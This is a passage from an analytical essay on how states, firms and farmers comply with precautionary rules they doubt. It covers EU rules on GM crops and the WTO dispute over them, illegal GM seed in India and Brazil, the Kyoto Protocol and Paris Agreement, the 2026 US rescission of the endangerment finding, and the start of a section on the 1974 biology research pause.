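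Food & Water Watch, an American campaign group, said before publication that the Academies took money from biotechnology firms and relied on "pro-GMO scientists". HealthyWomen's *Genetically Modified Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds* lists the review's funders as three foundations, the US Department of Agriculture and the Academies themselves. That answers the charge about money better than the charge about the scientists. But the committee also reached conclusions the industry would not have chosen. It found no sign that GM crops had made American yields rise faster, and it called the spread of resistant weeds and insects a major agricultural problem.

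### Why caution had support in Europe

A company that wants to sell a GM crop in the European Union must apply for permission. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, the European Commission drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it. They can approve or reject the draft only by a qualified majority, which requires enough countries and enough of the EU's population. On GM crops they have almost never reached one, so the Commission usually decides alone. Permission to sell GM food or animal feed lasts ten years, after which the company must apply again. The burden of proof is therefore on the company, as in the strong form of the precautionary principle.

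Under an earlier version of the system, approvals stopped in October 1998. The following June, five governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. No legislature voted for a halt, and the EU later denied that one had existed. After the labeling rules took effect, approvals resumed in May 2004 with an insect-resistant sweetcorn.

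The halt was popular with European consumers, largely because of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. After insisting for years that beef was safe, British ministers announced in March 1996 that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people who ate infected meat. American GM soybeans began arriving in European ports that autumn, with another set of official assurances. Vogel argues that the precautionary principle gained ground in Europe partly because people no longer believed experts could reliably identify such risks. The principle also gave the public's preferences more weight relative to scientific risk assessments. Shoppers lost little from precaution, because the first GM crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies.

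The United States was stricter than Europe about some other risks, including mad cow disease in donated blood and, earlier, CFCs in spray cans (Wiener and Rogers, 2002, *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*). Some European officials did not share the fears behind their own restrictions. In 1993 Martin Bangemann, the commissioner responsible for industry, said there was no health or ethical argument against a synthetic hormone that makes cows give more milk, but Europe still banned it.

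This kind of legitimacy applies only within a country's borders. French voters could help choose the government that blocked a new maize, but an Iowa farmer who wanted to sell it could not.

### What the WTO panel decided

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops. The WTO's agreement on food safety and plant and animal health requires a country to base its restrictions on a risk assessment and forbids keeping them without sufficient scientific evidence. Officials must also complete approval procedures "without undue delay". Europe was now the regulated party and had to defend its precaution to people its voters had not chosen.

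In September 2006 the panel reported that the EU had applied a moratorium in practice between June 1999 and August 2003, when the panel was set up (WTO 2006). It found that the moratorium had caused undue delay, as had the handling of 24 of the 27 products that the complainants listed. The panel also ruled against all the bans that individual member states had imposed on GM products already approved by the EU, because none of the bans was based on an adequate risk assessment.

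Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, describe the awkward position of the EU's lawyers in defending these national bans. The EU's own scientific bodies had judged the products safe, so the lawyers had to persuade the panel that those assessments were inadequate. Howse and Horn think the panel could have been more sensitive to the gaps in the assessments, though they accept that it would have been hard to defer to the doubters in this case.

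The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. IELP Blog's *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim ruling, lists other questions the panel left open, including whether GM and conventional products are legally alike and whether the EU may require approval before sale. Each side could therefore claim some success. The complainants had shown that Europe broke the rules, while the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* stresses that nobody had challenged a country's right to regulate GM crops strictly.

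Because the moratorium had already ended, the panel recommended no action on it. Canada settled with the EU in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. The United States asked for the right to retaliate, then suspended its request. In December 2010 the EU counted 34 GM products authorized since the case began, and the United States replied that none had been authorized since August, according to the WTO (2010). The US Trade Representative's page on the dispute, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, lists it as pending.

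The ruling probably helped speed up import approvals, although Europe's livestock farmers wanted those anyway because they rely on soy from the Americas. A trade court can find that a government took too long, but it can't order supermarkets to stock a product, and the ruling did not get Europeans to grow the crops or eat them willingly.

### Illegal seed in India and Brazil

In 2001 bollworms, caterpillars that eat cotton, devastated the crop in the Indian state of Gujarat. Fields of a hybrid called Navbharat 151 survived. Tests showed that it carried a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) for a protein that kills bollworms. India had not yet approved any GM crop, but farmers had planted roughly 10,000 hectares of this one. Regulators in Delhi ordered the crop destroyed. Farmers resisted, and the state government left most of it standing. In March 2002 the regulators approved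 three Bt cotton hybrids from another company. Within about a decade Bt cotton covered more than 90% of India's cotton land.

Many of the farmers probably didn't know in 2001 that their seed was genetically modified, because the company had sold it as an ordinary hybrid. The first planting is therefore poor evidence that they disbelieved in the hazard. Their refusal to burn the crop after learning what it was is better evidence.

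Ronald Herring, a political scientist at Cornell University, calls such varieties "stealth seeds". In his account, farmers and small breeders save, cross and resell GM seed outside the control of the regulator and the company that claims to own the technology. Bt cotton seed looks like any other cotton seed, so an inspector needs a test to identify it. Copies of Navbharat 151 kept circulating after legalization because they cost much less than the approved seed. Herring's account complicates the common picture of farmers as victims of seed corporations, because many of these farmers were using a corporation's technology without paying for it.

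In 1998 a consumer group and Greenpeace persuaded a Brazilian court to suspend the approval of soybeans that tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate. Farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, smuggled the seed in from Argentina. By 2003 most of the state's soy was GM, more than 80% by some estimates. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's party had opposed GM crops, but destroying the harvest would have ruined many farmers. His government legalized the sale of that year's harvest in March and the next planting in September. That planting officially covered about 3 million hectares. A 2005 law created a permanent system for approving GM crops.

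In June 2019, more than a thousand people gathered in the Akola district of Maharashtra, India, to watch members of a farmers' organization plant unapproved cotton that tolerated weedkiller. Other farmers openly planted a Bt eggplant that India had kept off the market since 2010. The maximum penalty for planting either crop was five years in prison, and the police opened cases against several farmers. The farmers took this risk in public, which suggests that they sincerely saw no danger in the crops. An official inquiry had already estimated that the unapproved cotton covered about 15% of the cotton area in India's main growing states.

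Popularity with farmers does not show that a crop is safe. A farmer can see that the bollworms have died but not that a gene is spreading to wild plants. Farmers who evaded the regulations also skipped the useful parts. Indian rules required farmers to plant some ordinary cotton beside the Bt crop, so that insects without resistance would survive and breed with resistant ones. Buyers of illegal seed did not get these instructions, and many buyers of legal seed ignored them. By the mid-2010s the pink bollworm had become resistant in much of the country.

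### Why exporters kept safe crops off the market

Canadian flax growers were at least as confident as the Indian farmers that GM crops were safe. Their government had approved a GM flax called Triffid in the late 1990s. But Europe bought most of Canada's flax and had not approved Triffid, so the growers' own organizations asked the government to cancel its registration, which it did in 2001. When traces turned up in European food in 2009, sales to Europe collapsed, and the industry began testing its seed to win the buyers back.

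Suppose a country grows 700,000 tonnes of flax a year, and a GM variety saves its farmers $20 a tonne, or $14 million in all. Suppose also that European buyers take 60% of the crop but will stop buying if they find GM flax in any shipment. If the country has to sell that share to other buyers for $100 a tonne less, it loses $42 million. A farmer with 500 tonnes still gains $10,000 from the seed, while other farmers bear most of the loss. An industry in this position wants a rule against the seed even if none of its members thinks the seed is dangerous.

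Similar calculations kept other crops off the market. Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-tolerant wheat in 2004 after North American growers warned that foreign millers would refuse it. At the time, Argentina generally approved new GM crops only once Europe had accepted them, even while it was suing Europe at the WTO. In 2006, traces of an unapproved GM rice were found in the US food supply. US regulators soon declared it safe, but American rice exports to Europe collapsed anyway. Bayer, which made the GM rice, later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million.

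| Crop | Legal where farmers grew it? | Did important buyers object? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bt cotton, Gujarat, 2001 | No | No | Farmers kept it, and India approved similar cotton in 2002 |
| Glyphosate-tolerant soy, southern Brazil, to 2003 | No | Some did | It spread until the government legalized it |
| Triffid flax, Canada, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Growers had it withdrawn |
| Glyphosate-tolerant wheat, North America, 2004 | Not yet | Yes | Monsanto shelved it |

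Differences among buyers can explain why the outcomes differed across the four cases. Disbelief in the hazard can't, because it was common in all of them. Cotton mills had no reason to care about a gene in the plant, and much of Brazil's soy went to customers who accepted GM beans. European flax buyers did care, they could test what arrived, and they bought too much for Canada to ignore. In the compliance condition, access to the European market made *m* large enough to replace both belief and fines.

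### Zambia and the Cartagena Protocol

The same market power also affected countries less able to bear the consequences. In 2002, drought left more than two million Zambians short of food, and the United States offered maize that was partly GM. President Levy Mwanawasa refused it, calling it poison, and confirmed his decision after sending a group of Zambian scientists abroad to study the evidence. Some neighboring countries accepted the maize once it had been milled so that nobody could plant it, but Zambia refused milled maize too.

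Zambian officials argued that their people eat maize at almost every meal, so the experience of Americans, who eat less of it, did not settle whether GM maize was safe. They also feared that GM maize would spread into Zambian fields and that the country would then lose its farm exports to Europe. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, the United States argued in its WTO case that Europe's moratorium had encouraged developing countries to restrict GM products. Aid agencies eventually found other food for Zambia, and it is hard to say how much hunger the refusal added.

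Zambia's right to refuse GM seed now has support in a treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000 and in force since 2003. Before the first shipment of GM seed for planting, the exporter must obtain the importing country's consent. The importing country assesses the risk and normally has 270 days to decide, though it can take longer if it asks for more information. Lighter rules apply to grain for food or processing. Under an annex to the protocol, a lack of scientific consensus need not indicate "a particular level of risk, an absence of risk, or an acceptable risk". Believers and doubters could both accept that wording, since it leaves each country to draw its own conclusion.

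The United States never joined the Protocol, a precautionary treaty, or the Convention on Biological Diversity, to which the Protocol belongs. Howse and Horn note that American negotiators nonetheless did much to shape the Protocol's text. Canada and Argentina had signed the Protocol but not ratified it when Howse and Horn were writing in 2009. These exporters, which did not believe in the hazard, sued the EU at the WTO. The EU cited the Protocol, but the panel refused to consider it, reasoning that a treaty could affect the interpretation of WTO law only if it bound every WTO member.

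The United States has not signed the Cartagena Protocol, but an American company that ships seed to a member country must follow that country's rules. The protocol's measures against non-members are less drastic than the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, but each importing country can refuse a cargo at the port, which is often enough to make exporters from non-member countries comply.

### How slowly a precaution changes

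Market pressure can make people comply with a rule they don't believe in, but there is no formal procedure for reversing that pressure. The exporters could sue the EU over its delays, but they could not appeal against European shoppers' habits. EU law also made change harder, because permissions to sell GM crops expired but the restrictions did not. Biologists, by contrast, took only a few years to relax the limits on gene-splicing that followed the 1975 Asilomar conference.

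Europe's first major adjustment was a 2015 EU law that let each member state ban the cultivation of GM crops on its territory for reasons such as farm policy, land use or economic effects. The law did not settle the safety dispute, but a government no longer had to claim a danger that the EU's scientists had not found. By October 2015, 17 countries and parts of two others had opted out of growing the one GM crop then cultivated commercially in the EU, an insect-resistant maize. Its owner, Monsanto, did not object. Spain went on growing roughly 100,000 hectares. The opt-out let each side keep its opinion, but it worked because a field stays in one country, and it would be much less useful against a hazard that crosses borders.

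A larger revision concerns gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. The best-known method, CRISPR, dates from 2012. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with the new techniques fell under the GM law of 2001, which predates those techniques. The European Commission finished a study of the problem in 2021 and proposed new rules in 2023. Parliament and the member states adopted them on June 17, 2026. The rules came into force on July 16 but will not apply until July 17, 2028.

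The new law divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. These plants are exempt from GM law once officials have verified that they qualify. Category 2 is for plants with more extensive changes, which still need a risk assessment and an authorization. At Parliament's request, the law keeps plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide out of category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Most existing GM crops have those traits. Countries can still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants but not of category 1 plants, according to Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories*.

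The older GM rules still covered all these plants in December 2026, and the Commission had not yet decided what evidence a company must supply to prove that its plant is in category 1. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) welcomes a dedicated framework but points out that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms have no equivalent route. For older GM crops with genes from other species, the main change in 25 years has been to let countries restrict them more easily.

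### What a mistaken precaution costs

If the doubters were right, Europe's restrictions were a false positive. Wiener and Rogers stress that the harm from such errors is not only financial, because a restricted technology might have protected health or the environment. The usual example is Golden Rice, a GM rice that researchers announced in 2000. They designed it to supply vitamin A, whose deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing, but a Philippine court revoked that approval in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a decade's delay.

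That figure holds only if the rice was ready and people would have eaten it. Other researchers, including Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, blame much of the delay on breeders' difficulty in producing a variety that yielded as well as ordinary rice. European policy was at most one cause among several. But a government weighing a precaution should count such losses, which are easy to overlook because the people who bear them often live elsewhere and cannot know what they missed.

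Europe's original caution may still have been reasonable, because in 1998 nobody had twenty years of health records to compare. Europe could wait partly because North Americans were eating the food in the meantime, and their experience produced much of the evidence that later reassured the National Academies. It is harder to defend Europe's decision to keep the older restrictions almost unchanged after that evidence arrived.

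Defenders of precaution reply that the dispute was never only about food safety, and they can point to ecological effects. In large British field trials that reported in 2003, fields of weedkiller-tolerant beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and fewer of some insects, such as bees and butterflies, than conventional fields. Fields of weedkiller-tolerant maize had more. The weedkillers caused the difference, not the inserted genes, but farmers adopt the crops to use those weedkillers. The National Academies' finding on resistance also supports the critics, who had warned that weeds and pests would adapt.

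Feeding trials also cannot resolve objections to seed ownership. Companies patent modified plants, and critics fear that farmers and small breeders will come to depend on a few suppliers. The European Parliament first wanted to ban all patents on gene-edited plants, according to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*. The final law allows them, with safeguards that protect affordability and farmers' access, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Farmers in India got around high seed prices illegally, in a way that organic farmers would not want.

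Even consumers who believe a food is safe may want to avoid it because of how it was produced. Howse and Horn compare this with religious dietary rules, which nobody would judge by laboratory tests. ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), which represents Austria's GM-free food sector, objects that the new law drops labeling and traceability for most gene-edited products. Category 1 seed will still carry a label, so farmers can avoid it, but bread made from the crop will not. A label costs far less than a ban and would let doubters and believers each buy what they want, although companies fear that shoppers would read it as a warning.

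Those who still believe in the hazard are now the ones going to court. Slovakia and a group including German organic plant breeders have filed separate cases against the new law, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September. The Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, cited health fears and called the law "just about business" (quoted in Czech in Týden's *Fico* (2026)). His government had also sued the EU that spring over its plan to end imports of Russian gas, so concern about plants may not be its only motive. The organic farmers' association BIO AUSTRIA (2026) argues that the law violates the precautionary principle. Yet Article 1, which two of the law's critics quote in *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou* (2026), commits the law to that principle. The EU's judges may now have to decide how far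 lawmakers can relax precautions while still claiming to follow the principle.

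## Early climate agreements: whether doubting states can be held to shared commitments

Europe could make American exporters comply with rules based on a fear they did not share by refusing their cargoes. In the climate negotiations that began in 1991, nobody had similar leverage over the United States, then the world's largest emitter of greenhouse gases. Negotiators therefore started with a loose agreement that almost any government could sign and planned to tighten it later, as they had done for ozone. By the end of 2012 they had tightened it once, but the United States was not bound by the result and Canada had withdrawn.

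### From Rio to Kyoto

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, signed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, aims to keep greenhouse gases below a level that would dangerously disturb the climate. Developed countries agreed to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, but faced no penalty for failing. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, attributes the lack of binding cuts to American demands. The loose terms did win over doubters, and the US Senate approved the convention by voice vote, encouraged by the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group that opposed mandatory cuts.

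Each country then had to prepare a plan. President Bill Clinton's 1993 plan relied entirely on voluntary measures, and within a year his officials could see that they would not be enough. In Berlin in 1995, the convention's members agreed to negotiate numerical limits with deadlines, for developed countries only. At this stage, starting with loose commitments was working as the convention's designers had hoped, even though much of American industry still disputed the science in public.

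In the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, developed countries agreed to bring their combined emissions an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012, according to the Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Information Project ClimateFacts.org 1997 TV Ads*. The target was a cut of 8% for the European Union, 7% for the United States and 6% for Japan. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty* records that American negotiators had arrived proposing only a return to 1990 levels.

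Under the Kyoto Protocol, a government could meet its target by cutting emissions at home, buying spare units from other governments, or earning credits by paying for projects that reduced emissions elsewhere. Each unit covered one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. A country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period. But it could demand an easier target for that period or refuse to take part, and the protocol had no trade restrictions like those that kept countries in the ozone treaty.

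### What the companies knew

Some of the doubt surrounding these talks was strategic. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal documents from Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil, and 72 peer-reviewed publications by the company's scientists. Twelve of these contained a total of sixteen forecasts of global temperature. Company scientists had built or run the models behind twelve of the forecasts, usually with academic colleagues.

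Supran and colleagues compared each forecast with the warming that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. Ten of the sixteen forecasts (63%) matched the observed trend within the margin of error. The share rose to 75% when they allowed for differences between the expected and actual buildup of greenhouse gases, and to 83% when they counted each graph or table once instead of every scenario in it. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, while academic and government models of the period gave 0.19°C. The company's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

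Exxon took a different position in public. An internal memo from 1988 recommended emphasizing the uncertainty in the science. In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming.

Two of the three researchers have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies. The university record for the study by Supran and colleagues lists as a funder the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has publicly criticized ExxonMobil's conduct. But anyone can check an old forecast against the temperature record. It is harder to infer what Exxon's executives believed from what its scientists calculated. One of the forecasts circulated widely among managers in 1982, so they could have learned what their scientists expected. Raymond may still have persuaded himself that the models were worthless, which would make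 his doubt motivated reasoning rather than pretense.

The Global Climate Coalition's files are more direct evidence. The National Association of Manufacturers set up the coalition in 1989. Its members came mainly from electricity, coal, steel and railroads, and a trade association represented the big oil companies. In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein of Mobil drafted a guide to the science for the coalition, writing that the basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions was "well established and cannot be denied". He also found the theories of the best-known dissenting scientists unconvincing. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* reports that members removed the passages on scientific agreement and the criticism of the dissenters before publication. The coalition's bulletin cited two of those dissenters in the same month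 as the draft.

The draft also discussed real uncertainties, which a member could honestly have thought important. But whoever removed the criticism of the dissenters knew that the coalition's own expert did not believe their claims.

In 1996 the coalition joined a campaign against Ben Santer, lead author of a chapter in which the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate. Governments endorsed the panel's report anyway, and BP left the coalition that October. Attacks on the science had become less useful, so the coalition relied more on arguments about cost. An internal Exxon memo from 1989, which Supran quoted in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, had already recommended more emphasis on "costs/political realities". Brulle reports that an economist who wrote studies for the coalition later admitted deliberately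 neglecting the cost of failing to act.

Before the Kyoto conference, the coalition and its allies launched a $13 million publicity campaign with the theme "It's not global and it won't work". People could agree with this objection to the remedy whatever they thought of the science.

### Why 95 senators agreed

On July 25, 1997, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited developed countries' emissions without scheduling limits for developing countries in the same period. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, so the vote signaled to President Clinton that the agreement his negotiators were working on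 would fail.

The senators disagreed about the danger. In a statement printed in the Congressional Record, Byrd worried about American industry but also spoke of "a looming threat to the global environment". James Inhofe of Oklahoma, who chaired the clean air subcommittee, gave a speech, printed in the Record under *Global Warming*, denying that the science was conclusive. Another 1997 speech in the Record relied on twenty years of satellite data that seemed to show the atmosphere failing to warm as the models predicted. Scientists later found errors in those data, but a senator could sincerely have trusted the data at the time.

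Some opponents of climate policy disliked the resolution for this reason. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Seizing the High Ground* argued that demanding cuts from every country made sense only if warming was a serious threat, so opponents who made that demand were "conceding the main points at issue". The senators had reached what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, but they used it to block a rule.

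The senators' objection to the exemption had merit. The resolution's sponsors expected emissions from developing countries to overtake those of developed countries as early as 2015, and China alone passed the United States in about 2006. No treaty that left developing countries out could have stopped greenhouse gases from building up. But rich countries had produced most of the gases already in the air, and in 1992 they had agreed to act first. The ozone treaty had given poorer countries extra time, whereas the senators wanted them to accept limits in the same period as rich countries. An objection to the remedy can also be strategic. Brulle argues that the Global Climate Coalition chose a similar demand in 1992 because developing countries would never accept it.

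The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. In a letter to four senators (The White House, *Text of a Letter from the President*, 2001), he objected that the protocol exempted 80% of the world and would harm the economy. He mentioned the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" only later in the letter, as one reason not to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. In *Press Release on Global Climate Change* (2001), Bush accepted a responsibility to reduce American emissions but again objected to the exemptions for China and India. The coalition could claim some credit for the rejection, since talking points for a White House meeting with its representatives that June included the statement that Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". However, staff preparing to meet lobbyists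 have reason to flatter them.

Cost and disbelief are hard to separate completely, because someone who expects severe harm will pay more to prevent it. Even so, better evidence of warming would probably not have been enough to get Kyoto through the Senate. In a later statement introducing climate legislation, Byrd called warming a "simple reality" and still repeated both conditions from 1997.

### Canada leaves and Russia joins

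Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, but its emissions kept rising. That year Stephen Harper, then leader of the opposition, called Kyoto a "socialist scheme" and said the scientific evidence was contradictory. By 2007, as prime minister, he was describing climate change as a grave threat, but his government still withdrew from the protocol. Point Carbon (2012), a firm of market analysts, estimated that Canada would have been 502.5 million units short if it had stayed. Covering that gap would have cost about $5 billion at $10 a unit, though Canada's environment minister put the cost at nearly $14 billion. Canada gave notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, before the deadline for handing over the units, so the protocol's 30% penalty never applied.

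Russia's government expressed more doubt in public than Canada's, yet it joined the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including developed countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States pulled out, the remaining developed countries could not reach the 55% emissions threshold without Russia.

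In 2003 President Vladimir Putin joked that in a warmer Russia people would spend less on fur coats. His economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, denied that carbon dioxide was dangerous and campaigned against ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. In May 2004 experts convened by the Russian Academy of Sciences advised Putin that the protocol had no scientific basis. A few days later the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Putin said this would help the protocol's chances. The Russian parliament ratified it in October, and it took effect in February 2005. Neither side published a formal exchange, but Putin's remark makes the link between the trade terms and ratification fairly clear.

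In the compliance condition, Russia's cost of obeying (*c*) was close to zero, because its target was to keep emissions at the 1990 level and they had already fallen by about a third when Soviet industry collapsed. The gain from joining (*m*) included European support at the World Trade Organization and the chance to sell spare emission units. Point Carbon put Russia's surplus at almost 5.9 billion units, more than eleven times Canada's shortfall. Russia could therefore join without its officials changing their minds about the science.

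The surplus was worth much less than Russia might have hoped. Morel and Shishlov (2014) note in *Ex-post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* that negotiators in 1997 had expected the United States to buy large numbers of units from the former Soviet bloc. Without that buyer, about 13 billion units were left over. Russia took no target for Kyoto's second period, which began in 2013. By then the surplus, one of the two benefits that had attracted Russia, was nearly worthless, and Russia had already obtained the other by joining the World Trade Organization in August 2012.

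### Compliance without much effort

Using final data for 2008–2012, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* that all the governments that stayed in the protocol had complied. Of the 36 countries that took part fully, 27 met their targets without needing to buy units or credits. The other nine, including Japan, Spain and Norway, emitted slightly more than their targets allowed and bought units and credits to cover the difference. Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined target.

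Most of that margin was "hot air", the campaigners' name for emission reductions that had happened in the former Soviet bloc before the protocol existed. Poland, for example, promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1988 level when they were already about 20% below it, according to *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?* (2012), an article in ECO, a newsletter that environmental groups publish at climate talks. The table combines the estimates by Shishlov and colleagues.

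| Who takes part, and what counts | Margin over the combined target, in billions of tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| The 36 countries, under the actual rules | 2.4 above |
| The same countries, without hot air | 0.2 above |
| The 36 countries plus the United States and Canada | 1.4 above |
| All 38 countries, without hot air | 0.8 short |

Neither hot air nor the absence of the United States and Canada alone explains why the group met its target. If negotiators had kept both countries in and set targets that accounted for the Soviet collapse, the group would have had to cut emissions considerably more. Morel and Shishlov, using earlier data and excluding forests and land use, estimate that it would have fallen short by 1.2 billion tonnes a year.

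The financial crisis also helped countries meet their targets. Between 2007 and 2009, developed countries' emissions fell by about 1.5 billion tonnes a year, roughly two-thirds of the fall after the Soviet collapse. Generous accounting rules for forests and land use brought Australia, Italy, New Zealand and Slovenia within their targets, and a special exemption let Iceland leave out about 14% of its emissions.

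Rich countries had also begun to import more of their manufactured goods. Morel and Shishlov report that, in the participating countries outside the former Soviet bloc, carbon dioxide emissions from the goods and services people consumed rose by 5.9% between 1990 and 2011. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that Kyoto commitments had reduced countries' domestic emissions by about 7% but not the emissions caused by their consumption.

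The governments followed the rules they had agreed on, so this was not evasion. It was closer to paper compliance, except that the negotiators themselves had written a treaty that countries could comply with without necessarily reducing the hazard, partly to keep reluctant countries in. Worldwide emissions rose by 37% between 1990 and 2010.

Kyoto may still have had some effect. Participating countries improved their mix of energy sources, while the United States and Canada barely did. But governments already moving away from oil and coal would also have found it easiest to stay in the treaty, and Morel and Shishlov did not try to estimate Kyoto's own contribution. They consider its systems for measuring and reporting emissions more valuable than its legal force, which they call "rather limited and virtual in practice". Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries must likewise report their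 emissions. They must also submit a target, but each chooses its own and has no legal duty to meet it.

### When a government rejects the premise

The Paris Agreement required very little of governments that doubted the hazard, but the United States still left it twice. President Donald Trump took the country out in November 2020, President Joe Biden brought it back three months later, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026. That month he also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 convention. In September 2025, he had told the United Nations that climate change was a "con job". He could leave both treaties without breaking any international rule, because each lets a member withdraw after a year's notice.

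Domestic law took longer to undo. In 2009 the EPA issued its *endangerment finding*, a formal determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Under the Clean Air Act, such a finding obliges the agency to regulate emissions from new vehicles. Trump's first administration weakened the vehicle standards but left the finding alone. On February 12, 2026, the EPA rescinded it and repealed all the vehicle standards that depended on it. In September the agency also repealed most of its 2024 limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson 2026) reports that health and environmental groups have challenged both actions and that no court had issued a final decision on either by December 8.

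The EPA argued, among other things, that regulating vehicle emissions would be futile. In its proposal, the agency based this argument on a draft report by a small group of researchers who dispute mainstream climate science. A federal court found that the group had violated transparency laws. According to a motion by about twenty states and their allies, the EPA then replaced the report with a new analysis that the public had no chance to examine. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes the motion but considers it trivial. Futility is an objection to the remedy, so judges could accept it without deciding whether the climate is in danger.

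The case has moved slowly. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) reports that in April the court set dates only for preliminary motions. By mid-August it had set no schedule for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a website hostile to climate regulation. Menton, who supports the repeal, suspects that the challengers want to delay a ruling until a Democratic president could restore the finding in 2029. The challengers say they want the EPA to redo its analysis properly. Car companies planning models for the 2030s cannot know which rules will apply.

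The endangerment finding, an official judgment about the hazard, was vulnerable because so many rules depended on it and the agency that made it could withdraw it. An administration that doubted the hazard would find it much harder to discard the list of hazardous air pollutants that Congress enacted in 1990. A law on frontier AI that took effect only after an agency found a catastrophic risk would have the same weakness. Lawmakers could avoid this by writing the duties into the statute, although a later legislature could still repeal them.

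### Whether cheap technology did more than belief

Clean technology has kept spreading under governments that reject climate policy, which suggests that prices may matter more than beliefs or treaties. Electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010, and battery prices fell by a similar proportion. Texas, whose leaders have fought federal climate rules for years, produces more wind power than any other state. A rancher who thinks global warming is a hoax can still earn rent by leasing land for turbines.

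This account fits the years since 2012 better than the Kyoto period. Morel and Shishlov found that cleaner energy in Western countries up to 2012 came mainly from replacing oil with gas, and only slightly from renewables. People who believed in the hazard also helped bring prices down. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high payments for solar power, and the resulting demand helped manufacturers, above all in China, learn to make panels cheaply. Texas's wind industry also began with a mandate, in a 1999 law signed by Governor George W. Bush. Belief and regulation funded much of the early learning, and buyers who did not share the belief or face the rules could then benefit from the lower prices.

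The policies remained reversible despite low prices. In 2025 Congress cut short the tax credits for wind and solar power, and the Trump administration tried to stop several offshore wind farms. Old power plants also kept running despite cheap solar panels, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024. The approach also depends on a safeguard having some other use. The owner of a solar panel can sell the electricity it produces, but a mill owner gets no such income from an explosion vent, which is useful only in an explosion.

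## Pauses on risky biological research: whether experts can be bound by a danger they dispute

In the debates over ozone and climate, governments could rely on specialists who had studied the hazard and mostly come to believe in it. Governments regulating dangerous biology lack that support because the specialists disagree with one another and are themselves the people being restricted. In the 1970s biologists paused some of their own gene-splicing experiments, then accepted strict rules that several of the best qualified thought unnecessary. Since 2012 they have argued over *gain-of-function* research, which in this dispute means work that may make a pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) more transmissible or more harmful.

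### The pause that biologists imposed on themselves

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. Researchers had recently learned to combine DNA from different species, and two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had developed the technique. The signatories asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments involving toxins, drug resistance and tumor viruses, while acknowledging that nobody had demonstrated the possible danger. No confirmed breach of the pause is known.

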